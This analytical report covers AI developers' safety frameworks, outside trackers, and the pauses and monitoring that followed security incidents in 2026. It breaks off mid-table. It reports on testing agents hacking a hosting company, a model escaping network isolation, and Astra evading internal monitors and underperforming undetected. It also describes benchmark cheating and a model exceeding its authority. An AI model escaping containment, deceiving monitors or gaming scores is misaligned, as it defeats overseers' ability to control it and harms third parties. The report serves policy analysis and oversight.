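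METR's counts differ from SaferAI's findings for a similar reason. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment, but Stelling and colleagues report that most frameworks use discretionary language about pausing, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A framework with this wording still counts as having a halting condition. Anthropic's version 3.0 would probably count too, because it promises a delay in two scenarios, even though Anthropic had withdrawn its general commitment. Counting the parts of a framework helps show what a company has left out, but it reveals little about promises that were weakened rather than removed.

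### Outlook, selection and what trackers cannot see

Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own rule on GPT-5.3-Codex. Another, Robert Trager, holds a post at GovAI, which published its own analysis of Anthropic's version 3.0.

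A shared outlook affects some findings more than others. Anyone can check whether xAI changed "would" to "may", whatever they think about the future of AI. But how harshly people judge a company for withdrawing a pause commitment depends on how likely they think it is that a pause will be needed, and those who fear a catastrophe will tend to mark it down more. Even so, people in this field do not all agree. GovAI was cautiously favourable about version 3.0, while the institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitment.

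Commercial and working relationships raise a similar problem. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's ranking, with 24%. SaferAI discloses its role and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check them. But SaferAI based its benchmark on its own earlier work on risk management, so a company that takes its advice is likely to score well.

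The choice of companies also affects the results. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework, so its median of 18% leaves out those that promised one in Seoul and failed to deliver it, while the Index includes some of them. Mistral, a French developer that received an F for frameworks, told Axios that the Index penalises open models, because customers who download such a model can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair objection to some of the Index's other measures, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. A company can write rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release openly, and OpenAI's framework already requires different tests if the company plans to release a model's weights.

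SaferAI's before-and-after comparison covers an even narrower selection. It includes xAI and Google DeepMind because they happened to revise their frameworks during the study. The researchers did not compare Anthropic's or OpenAI's earlier revisions in the same way, so the comparison can't show which leading company loosened its framework most.

The most serious limitation is that a framework's text is a poor guide to what its developer does. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) says a SaferAI score of 100% means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary way, and SaferAI's own scale uses similar language. But the researchers read only the frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising a lot. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of the second problem, because it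 released Grok 4 without a safety report after committing in its framework to share test results.

Scoring the text of frameworks also gives companies an incentive to write them to score well. A developer could gain marks by describing its committees and threat models in more detail, and lose few for making its pause commitment conditional. Anthropic and Meta did not necessarily do this, but their rising grades in the Index show that it is possible.

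Some trackers avoid this problem by testing the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks of how models behave. One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. Results like these can show that a model is unsafe, but not whether its developer ran the tests its framework required before releasing it.

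Somebody needs access to a company's records to find that out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a body dealing with superintelligence, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors could check whether a developer follows its framework, but the public would benefit fully only if they could also publish their findings. SaferAI gave all twelve companies in its study 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic has since made a limited promise of this kind for the outside reviews its policy requires.

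## Tightening after the security incidents of 2026

Outside trackers mostly judge what developers publish, but in the second half of 2026 developers changed their practices more than their published frameworks. OpenAI interrupted its own training more than once and held back a model. Anthropic paused some training months after withdrawing its promise to pause. These steps are the best evidence that developers have not become steadily less cautious since 2023, although few changed the text of a framework.

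### The July incident and the first pauses

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI, says that around 700 agents took part and that OpenAI called the event a potential "warning shot" for loss of control. According to headlines from Constellation Research, Anthropic's Claude hacked three companies, and AISI found 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

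OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it already used for customers to its own tests, and it later concluded from retrospective tests that they would have prevented the incident.

Five months earlier, OpenAI had argued that its framework did not require safeguards against misalignment when employees used GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework's rule on these safeguards covers large-scale internal deployment, and the agents in the July incident were taking a test, so a stricter reading might not have prevented the incident. But in both cases OpenAI had paid less attention to what a model might do inside the company than to what customers might do with it.

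OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It first paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. That stop lasted two weeks, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

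OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that researchers whose work fell short of the new requirements would have to wait until it met them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

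OpenAI had another reason for caution that summer besides the Hugging Face incident. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused employees' access to a model trained for long tasks, because limited use had revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI restored some access after adding new tests and monitoring. No threshold in its framework required the pause, since the company had put long-range autonomy on its research list in 2025.

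### Astra and the rule for Critical models

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

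Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI restricted work on the model because of test results and expert assessments, without waiting for proof. This is how a safety framework is supposed to work. On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its 2025 rule, which requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Slowing development falls short of the halt described in the rule. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new security requirements, while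 a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

This would comply with the rule if OpenAI had already specified its Critical standard by 7 August. That day it listed controls, including isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. But on 18 August it wrote that it had been defining stronger security requirements since the July incident. If the standard was still unfinished in early August, the rule, read strictly, required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra, and it did not.

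OpenAI could answer that the halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and that it made this finding only on 1 September, when its safeguards were ready. The wording allows that defence, but a pause commitment is much weaker than it appears if the developer can avoid a halt by delaying the formal finding. OpenAI was stricter than the rule in one respect. The rule ends the halt once the company has specified its safeguards, but OpenAI kept work paused until they were in place.

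So OpenAI largely served the rule's purpose and may have complied with its wording, though its announcements do not give the date it settled the Critical standard. It clearly missed its own 2025 expectation that it would update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level under the old text, two weeks after OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

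### How good the safeguards were

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after suspecting that it was Critical. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

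OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the July behaviour by giving it very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, so it most directly shows that Astra avoids a failure the company already knew about.

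OpenAI was relying more on monitoring, but its newest model, Astra, was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI monitors its models for bad behaviour partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra could also underperform without detection when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

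In August OpenAI promised to involve government agencies and AI safety organisations in testing, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. But it was OpenAI itself that decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, the company reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks only weeks before its first Critical finding.

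### The second pause and the shelved model

OpenAI had held back a large training run for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place. On 20 September a research model in training got past the network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site.

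The September incident counts against OpenAI's judgement that its research environments were secure enough, because isolating risky work from the internet was one of the main improvements it had announced in August. Nothing in the accounts suggests harm on the scale the framework covers. The company has since built a "Control Room" system that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to shut itself down.

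The pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited this as a reason for common standards across the industry. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a less damaging measure, so the pause is better evidence of caution than another document would have been.

OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back models like this one when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The delay to the series may have been short, since Gray Swan's tracker included GPT-6.2 Astra in December. Even a short delay would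 serve the purpose of a pause commitment if the later model behaves better.

### Guidelines on safety cases

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They are more specific than most of the framework. Under the guidelines, developers should check that training data doesn't reward a model for cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. A monitoring system should be able to pause a training run automatically and alert a staff member.

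The guidelines are meant to lead towards safety cases. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this approach, if Wren belonged to OpenAI, the company would have to argue that Wren's training was safe before going ahead, and could not just cite the fact that no test had found a problem.

But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models by employees and customers. OpenAI expects the guidelines to change and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. A developer that ignored one of these practices would therefore be going against its own advice but not breaking a commitment.

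By 18 November OpenAI's language was firmer. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before release. It also said OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it monitors all internal uses of these models that involve tools.

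These rules fill a gap, because OpenAI's 2025 framework focused on release for all but the most dangerous models. Their oversight is looser, however. The framework makes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a dangerous model's safeguards are sufficient, and as long as the framework remains in force, that duty still applies to the release of a High or Critical model. But OpenAI wrote that the group "may" review decisions under the new rules, so its involvement in the new reviews at earlier stages appears to be optional.

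### The missing rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but no new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI revised the Model Spec, a separate document, in October. The April 2025 framework therefore still seems to apply, including the three tracked categories, the halt for Critical models and the competitor clause.

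OpenAI's August announcement describes the changes only roughly. OpenAI wants the new version to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to take better account of future models and the environments they work in. It promised to involve external organisations as it develops the approach. It did not mention bringing persuasion back or removing the competitor clause, so a framework that is stricter about training could still let OpenAI weaken a safeguard because a rival has done so.

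In late November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor their models. Monitoring is a sensible place to start, given what OpenAI found with Astra.

The proposed measurement is less convincing. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A limit defined this way would need much more work before anyone could enforce it.

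### Anthropic's pauses and the promise of embedded evaluators

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had also halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its framework did not require it to pause, because the two promises of delay that remained after February applied only to highly capable models, and Anthropic did not declare that threshold met until November.

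The six-week postponement of a training run in November is a less clear case, because by then those promises could have applied. But Dario Amodei called the delay proactive, which suggests Anthropic did not think its policy required it. InfoCom reports that the company also said it had made the decision independently of any security incidents.

Anthropic paused training twice in the same year that it gave up its unilateral promise to do so. This supports the company's claim that it can act cautiously without a binding rule, and weakens the prediction that it would no longer pause once nothing forced it to. Both pauses were fairly short, though, and Anthropic chose when they began and ended. A six-week delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if waiting meant losing its competitive position.

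In September, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Developers have judged their own compliance throughout this record, a weakness that embedded evaluators could address. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records in August could have established when the company specified its Critical standard. METR had already shown the value of such access by calculating how close Anthropic's August figures came to its threshold for AI research. The pledges will achieve much less if the evaluators see only what the company selects or can't publish their conclusions. Government pressure may also supersede the pledges, since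 the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December.

### Which steps a framework required

The table sorts the main steps by whether an existing framework required them. Some entries are judgements, because OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards during development of a Critical model but doesn't specify what to do if they fail.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Did an existing framework require it? |
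|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses employees' access to a long-running model | Disclosed in July | No |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Announced in August | Apparently not |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stricter controls | August | Yes, and perhaps a complete halt |
| OpenAI holds back its largest run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Probably, if it expected them to be Critical |
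| OpenAI strengthens safeguards before releasing Astra | August and September | Yes |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days | September | Arguably, because safeguards had failed |
| OpenAI publishes guidelines for reinforcement learning | September | No, this is a new text, but not a binding one |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn | Arguably, if its safeguards were insufficient |
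| OpenAI requires a safety review between stages | Described in November | Only in part; OpenAI set this out in a new post |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | August | No |
| Anthropic postpones a training run by six weeks | November | Not on its own account |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators | September | No |

The clearest successes for a written framework all involve Astra. OpenAI had defined a Critical level for cyberattacks in 2023 and revised the definition in 2025. When Astra appeared to reach that level, the company restricted its work and told the public within a day. Without the definition, OpenAI could have treated Astra as just a better version of Sol. This is an argument for keeping thresholds and pause commitments even when a developer applies them imperfectly.

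Most of the other steps depended on decisions executives made after something had gone wrong. Those decisions were often stricter than the frameworks, and OpenAI in particular did far more in the autumn than its 2025 framework required. But a company can reverse such a decision more easily than a written rule. OpenAI could let frontier models use the live internet during training again, abandoning one of its most important new protections, without revising its Preparedness Framework. A tracker that compares versions of that document would not show the change.

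## Whether competition explains the loosening

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models and training in late 2026, though there was no sign that their race had slowed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that the gap between American developers is rarely more than a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve. The delays fit poorly with the most common explanation of the loosening, that competition forces companies to abandon their promises. Competition may still explain much of the loosening, but three other explanations also fit parts of it.

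### Four explanations and what each predicts

If competition caused the loosening, we would expect developers to have loosened the rules that slow them down, such as pauses and long tests, and to have done so when rivals were close. We would expect their new wording to mention rivals, and one company's loosening to make another's more likely. Competition could also raise standards if customers or recruits prefer careful companies.

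A second possibility is that developers learned that their early rules were badly calibrated. If so, they would explain what had gone wrong and replace a bad rule with one that serves the same purpose better. They would probably also find that some rules were too lax and tighten them.

Rules may also become burdensome once models reach the thresholds, because a promise about a dangerous model requires nothing while no such model exists. On this view, developers keep the promises that are far from applying and weaken the ones about to apply, whatever their rivals are doing.

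Finally, law and politics can change the purpose of a voluntary framework. A developer might write more cautiously once a court could enforce the framework, or give up a promise it had made mainly to encourage regulation if the regulation never came. If this explains the loosening, changes to the frameworks should follow legal and political events more closely than model releases.

Cost and competition are hard to separate, because a delay costs more when customers can go elsewhere. But a developer without rivals would also lose sales while it held back a model, so cost alone could lead it to drop a promise to pause. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it kept its promise to delay when it has a clear lead but dropped the promise for a close race with a careless competitor. This suggests that competition mattered, since cost alone would have given Anthropic reason to drop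 the promise in both cases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company that rarely expects a clear lead loses little by promising to delay when it has one.

### The main changes side by side

The table covers eight revisions that loosened a framework and the main tightening since 2025. Parts of a revision that had different reasons have separate rows. The release column gives the time between the change and the developer's nearest launch of a new top model. The rival column gives a recent launch of a comparable model by a competitor.

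| Change | Direction | Stated reason | Developer's nearest top release | Had a rival just released a comparable model? | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Oct 2024: Anthropic tests less often and drops its fixed buffer | Looser | Rushed tests; no reliable way to predict the buffer | 7 days later | Yes, o1-preview, 33 days earlier | Learning |
| 15 Oct 2024: Anthropic widens its exception for careless rivals | Looser | Its own extra risk would be small | 7 days later | Yes, o1-preview, 33 days earlier | Competition |
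| 4 Feb 2025: Google DeepMind makes its security levels depend on others | Apparently looser | Others may not adopt the same protection | 1 day later | Yes, o3-mini, 4 days earlier | Competition |
| 31 Mar 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define the next safety level first | Looser | Thresholds do not come in neat levels | 35 days earlier | Yes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6 days earlier | Learning or cost |
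| 15 Apr 2025: OpenAI drops persuasion | Looser | Society has to respond; the risk fails new criteria | 1 day later | Yes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 days earlier | Learning or cost |
| 15 Apr 2025: OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Looser | Focus on marginal risk | 1 day later | Yes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 days earlier | Competition |
| 15 Apr 2025: OpenAI lets automated tests suffice for some models | Looser | More frequent releases | 1 day later | Yes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 days earlier | Competition or learning |
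| 14 May 2025: Anthropic stops requiring protection against more kinds of insider | Looser | These insiders add little to the risk | 8 days later | Yes, o3, 28 days earlier | Cost or learning |
| 20 Aug 2025: xAI changes "would" to "may" and drops thresholds | Looser | None | 42 days earlier | Yes, GPT-5, 13 days earlier | Cost or competition |
| 22 Sep 2025: Google DeepMind lets comparison with rivals support a release | Looser | None clear | 57 days later | Yes, GPT-5, 46 days earlier | Competition |
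| 22 Sep 2025: Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold | Stricter | Its research on how AI manipulates people | 57 days later | Yes, GPT-5, 46 days earlier | Learning |
| 24 Feb 2026: Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment | Looser | Rivals, unclear tests, politics, and rules too hard to meet alone | 19 days earlier | Yes, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5 days earlier | All four |
| 7 Aug 2026: OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Stricter in practice | It could not rule out the Critical level | 27 days later | Probably | None; counts against cost |
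| 18 Aug 2026: OpenAI announces training pauses and wider monitoring | Stricter in practice | The July incident | 16 days later | Probably | Learning or politics |
| 20 Sep 2026: OpenAI stops training for 11 days | Stricter in practice | A model got past its isolation | 17 days earlier | Probably | Learning or politics |
| 30 Nov 2026: Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks | Stricter in practice | A higher standard of safety | The delayed model is still untrained | Probably | Politics or competition |

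Nine of the sixteen rows fit more than one explanation. Among the eleven loosening rows, competition is a possible explanation in seven, learning in six, cost in five and politics in one. These labels are judgements, and another reader could label several rows differently. For example, OpenAI's removal of persuasion could also have a competitive reason, because its rivals' frameworks did not cover persuasion at the time.

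Four of the loosening rows support only the competition explanation, but all four are provisions that refer to other developers. They show that companies considered rivals when writing the rules, not that rivals forced them to add these provisions, since a company under no pressure could also accept the argument from marginal risk. There is no public evidence that any company has used one of these provisions to release a model.

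Rivals launch models so often that a recent launch is almost no evidence that competition explains a revision. All eight revisions came within seven weeks after a rival released a comparable model. If a developer has four rivals, each launching a new top model every four months independently of the others, there is about an 88% chance on a randomly chosen day that at least one has done so in the past seven weeks. Eight revisions made on random days would all fall within seven weeks after a launch about a third of the time.

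The timing of developers' own launches is more informative. Four of the eight revisions came within eight days of the company launching a new top model. If a company launches one every four months, about 13% of days fall that close to a launch, so chance alone would put about one of the eight revisions there. The probability of four or more is roughly one in seventy.

This rough calculation suggests that revisions cluster around launches, but three of the four explanations can account for that. A company may want to ship before a rival, may realize that a rule is about to become burdensome, or may learn during final preparations that a rule makes no sense. It may also publish its documents together. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision also had a political deadline, under the Seoul commitments. Gallagher notes that xAI's fuller framework of August 2025 came six months after the date xAI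 had set itself under those commitments, which puts the deadline in February.

### What the developers say

Anthropic has been the most explicit about its reasons, and competition is not the only one. In its February 2026 announcement, it blamed ambiguous tests, the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone, and "an anti-regulatory political climate." The first reason is something Anthropic learned and the last is political, so neither is about competition. The difficulty of acting alone is only partly about competition, because a company that needs help from national security agencies would need it even without rivals.

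Anthropic also said that policymakers were now prioritising competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. By this reasoning, a unilateral promise made sense as a first step towards rules for everyone, but much less sense once nobody else followed.

This political explanation fits Anthropic's withdrawal better than it fits the other changes. Seven of the eight revisions came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so its requirement that companies follow their published frameworks can't have directly prompted them. The law appears mainly to have led companies to write second documents.

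Statements about competition are more common. Kaplan cited rivals who were "blazing ahead", and Karnofsky described pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. Gallagher adds that Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. OpenAI said in November that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It has also said that its autumn pause hurt its competitive position.

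Blaming rivals helps a company that has just dropped a promise, because it sounds better than admitting that the promise was a mistake and supports a call for common rules. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, critics of Amodei's regulatory proposals asked whether the proposals would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards.

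Asianet Newsable reports that Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days may be a rough measure of the extra delay Amodei thinks one company can't take on alone. A less flattering reading is that he risks little by asking for a long wait, because Congress may never require it.

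Amodei was campaigning for regulation before the autumn. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), treats the size of AI risks as partly dependent on developers' choices, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. That view gives a company a reason both to act on its own and to want regulation.

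### Competition to look careful

Competition can also raise standards. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

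Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other company about what recruits care about. He also objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages rivals to speed up as well as to copy its safeguards.

Some of the tightening in 2026 did spread this way. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, and its proposal for limits on superintelligence appeared a few hours after Amodei presented his ideas for legislation, according to InfoCom. But these were mostly pledges and proposals, which companies can copy within hours. A costly safeguard takes much longer to copy and is harder for outsiders to confirm.

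Anthropic's record also contains evidence on both sides. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin listed troubling decisions, including withdrawing the pause commitment and signing compute deals worth $500 billion, and cited a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with decisions in which Anthropic had given something up, such as aggressively filtering biology questions, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

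Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his examples. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did. A delay might reflect caution, a shortage of computing power or a fear of bad publicity, and these would look much the same from outside.

### The prediction of July 2024

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the competition argument well before most of these revisions. Gallagher quotes their claim that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that frontier AI needs enormous sums from investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that get in the way of returns. In their view, even a company that starts out caring about safety would have to behave like one that maximises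 profit.

The prediction fits what happened to Anthropic's pause commitment, which the company withdrew 19 months later because it expected the promise to become a serious handicap. It also fits the change to the insider rule eight days before Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic implemented the rest of ASL-3 for that model, at real expense, when its main rivals apparently had much weaker safeguards. OpenAI restricted Astra when a rule written years earlier came close to applying. Neither company discarded its whole framework, and "easily" poorly describes a change that Anthropic's staff had discussed for more than a year.

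Part of the problem is that Hermle and Leicht's sentence has no deadline and no measure of inconvenience, so whenever a company keeps a rule, someone can say the rule was not yet inconvenient enough. A testable version would be, for instance, that no leading developer will delay a finished model by more than a month for safety reasons while a rival has a comparable one on sale. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra might already have contradicted that, depending on when the model was finished.

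The part about investors is easier to test. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised $81 billion, so shareholders could react to its safety decisions within hours. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay. This suggests that shareholders don't punish every delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price and investors may expect the delay to cost very little.

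Anthropic also declared shortly before the listing that its threshold for AI research had been met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the news drew criticism from the Future of Life Institute and Max Tegmark. A company interested only in its share price might have delayed the declaration, but by then Anthropic's policy attached much weaker duties to the threshold, and a company that sells shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose its risks.

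The forum essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defense of these policies, argued that even preliminary ones like Anthropic's reduced risk, because they created urgency around protective measures and made a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready. The first claim has held up well, as the classifiers built for ASL-3 show. The second is doubtful, because most of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents or executives' decisions and no framework clearly required them. The essay also said, as the pessimists do, that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

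### Technical reasons and small gains

Learning from experience is the best explanation for some changes that brought little commercial benefit. Anthropic's longer testing interval saved its staff some work, but no launch depended on it. The same review disclosed that the company had replaced placeholder tests for autonomy with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring it to amend the text first. Anthropic then removed the ambiguity.

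But if developers had simply guessed wrong in 2023, they should have found about as many rules that were too lax as too strict. They did find some that were too lax. OpenAI made its top cyber threshold stricter in 2025, and Anthropic added a threshold for sabotage in 2026. Still, Anthropic's main lesson from its first year was that it needed more flexibility.

Even without pressure from rivals, honest companies could loosen their rules for a period and then suddenly tighten them, because of how they learn about their mistakes. Staff run into an overly strict rule every time they prepare a release, and they complain about it, so developers find out early. They learn that a rule is too lax only when something goes wrong, often in an accident. In OpenAI's internal tests, for example, nobody was watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face until after the attack.

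### Research on races and voluntary rules

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known formal model of a safety race. In its model, several teams try to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

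Suppose two teams in the model know each other's capability, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without risking being overtaken. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%. A leader that is 1 or more ahead can be completely careful. Under its revised policy, Anthropic similarly promises to wait only while it has a significant lead.

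Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger and, to their surprise, that the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Their theory assumes a single prize and one final release. Real developers launch several AI models a year and can recover from losing one round, so the theory probably overstates the pressure on any one decision. It shows how competition could erode safety, but it can't establish how much of the actual loosening competition caused.

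Research on the chemical industry has data, but the setting is less similar to frontier AI. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, the industry adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used records of toxic emissions from American plants to compare member companies with non-members. It found no sign that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. It attributed this to the lack of explicit sanctions for members that didn't keep their promises.

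*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reached the more favourable result that participation reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion hurts the company that owns the plant, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. If the same holds for AI, developers should be better at keeping their own agents contained than at delaying a profitable model for the public's sake. The tightening of 2026 partly fits this pattern, because most of it concerned models escaping from tests and training. The comparison is loose, though, because chemical companies had plants already operating and regulators who could inspect them.

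SaferAI's scores also allow a comparison between developers at the frontier and those behind it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 24 of 65 criteria (37%). They suggest that such companies may publish ambitious rules more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out, which would support the view that the burden of carrying out rules explains the loosening. But these companies were seven of the twelve scored. The leading five still had more than their share of the top scores, so the result isn't strong evidence that companies behind the frontier find ambitious promises easier to make.

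### Steady decline or a reaction to events

People often describe this history as a decay of safety commitments. Taken literally, this would mean that each commitment has roughly the same chance of weakening every year. If that chance were 20%, about half of today's commitments would remain intact after three years, and a forecaster could project later years at the same rate.

The record fits another pattern better. Promises weaken as they come close to binding, and practice tightens after accidents. Six rules offer a small test because a particular model had reached them or was close:

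| Rule | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standards | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applied them after narrowing the insider rule |
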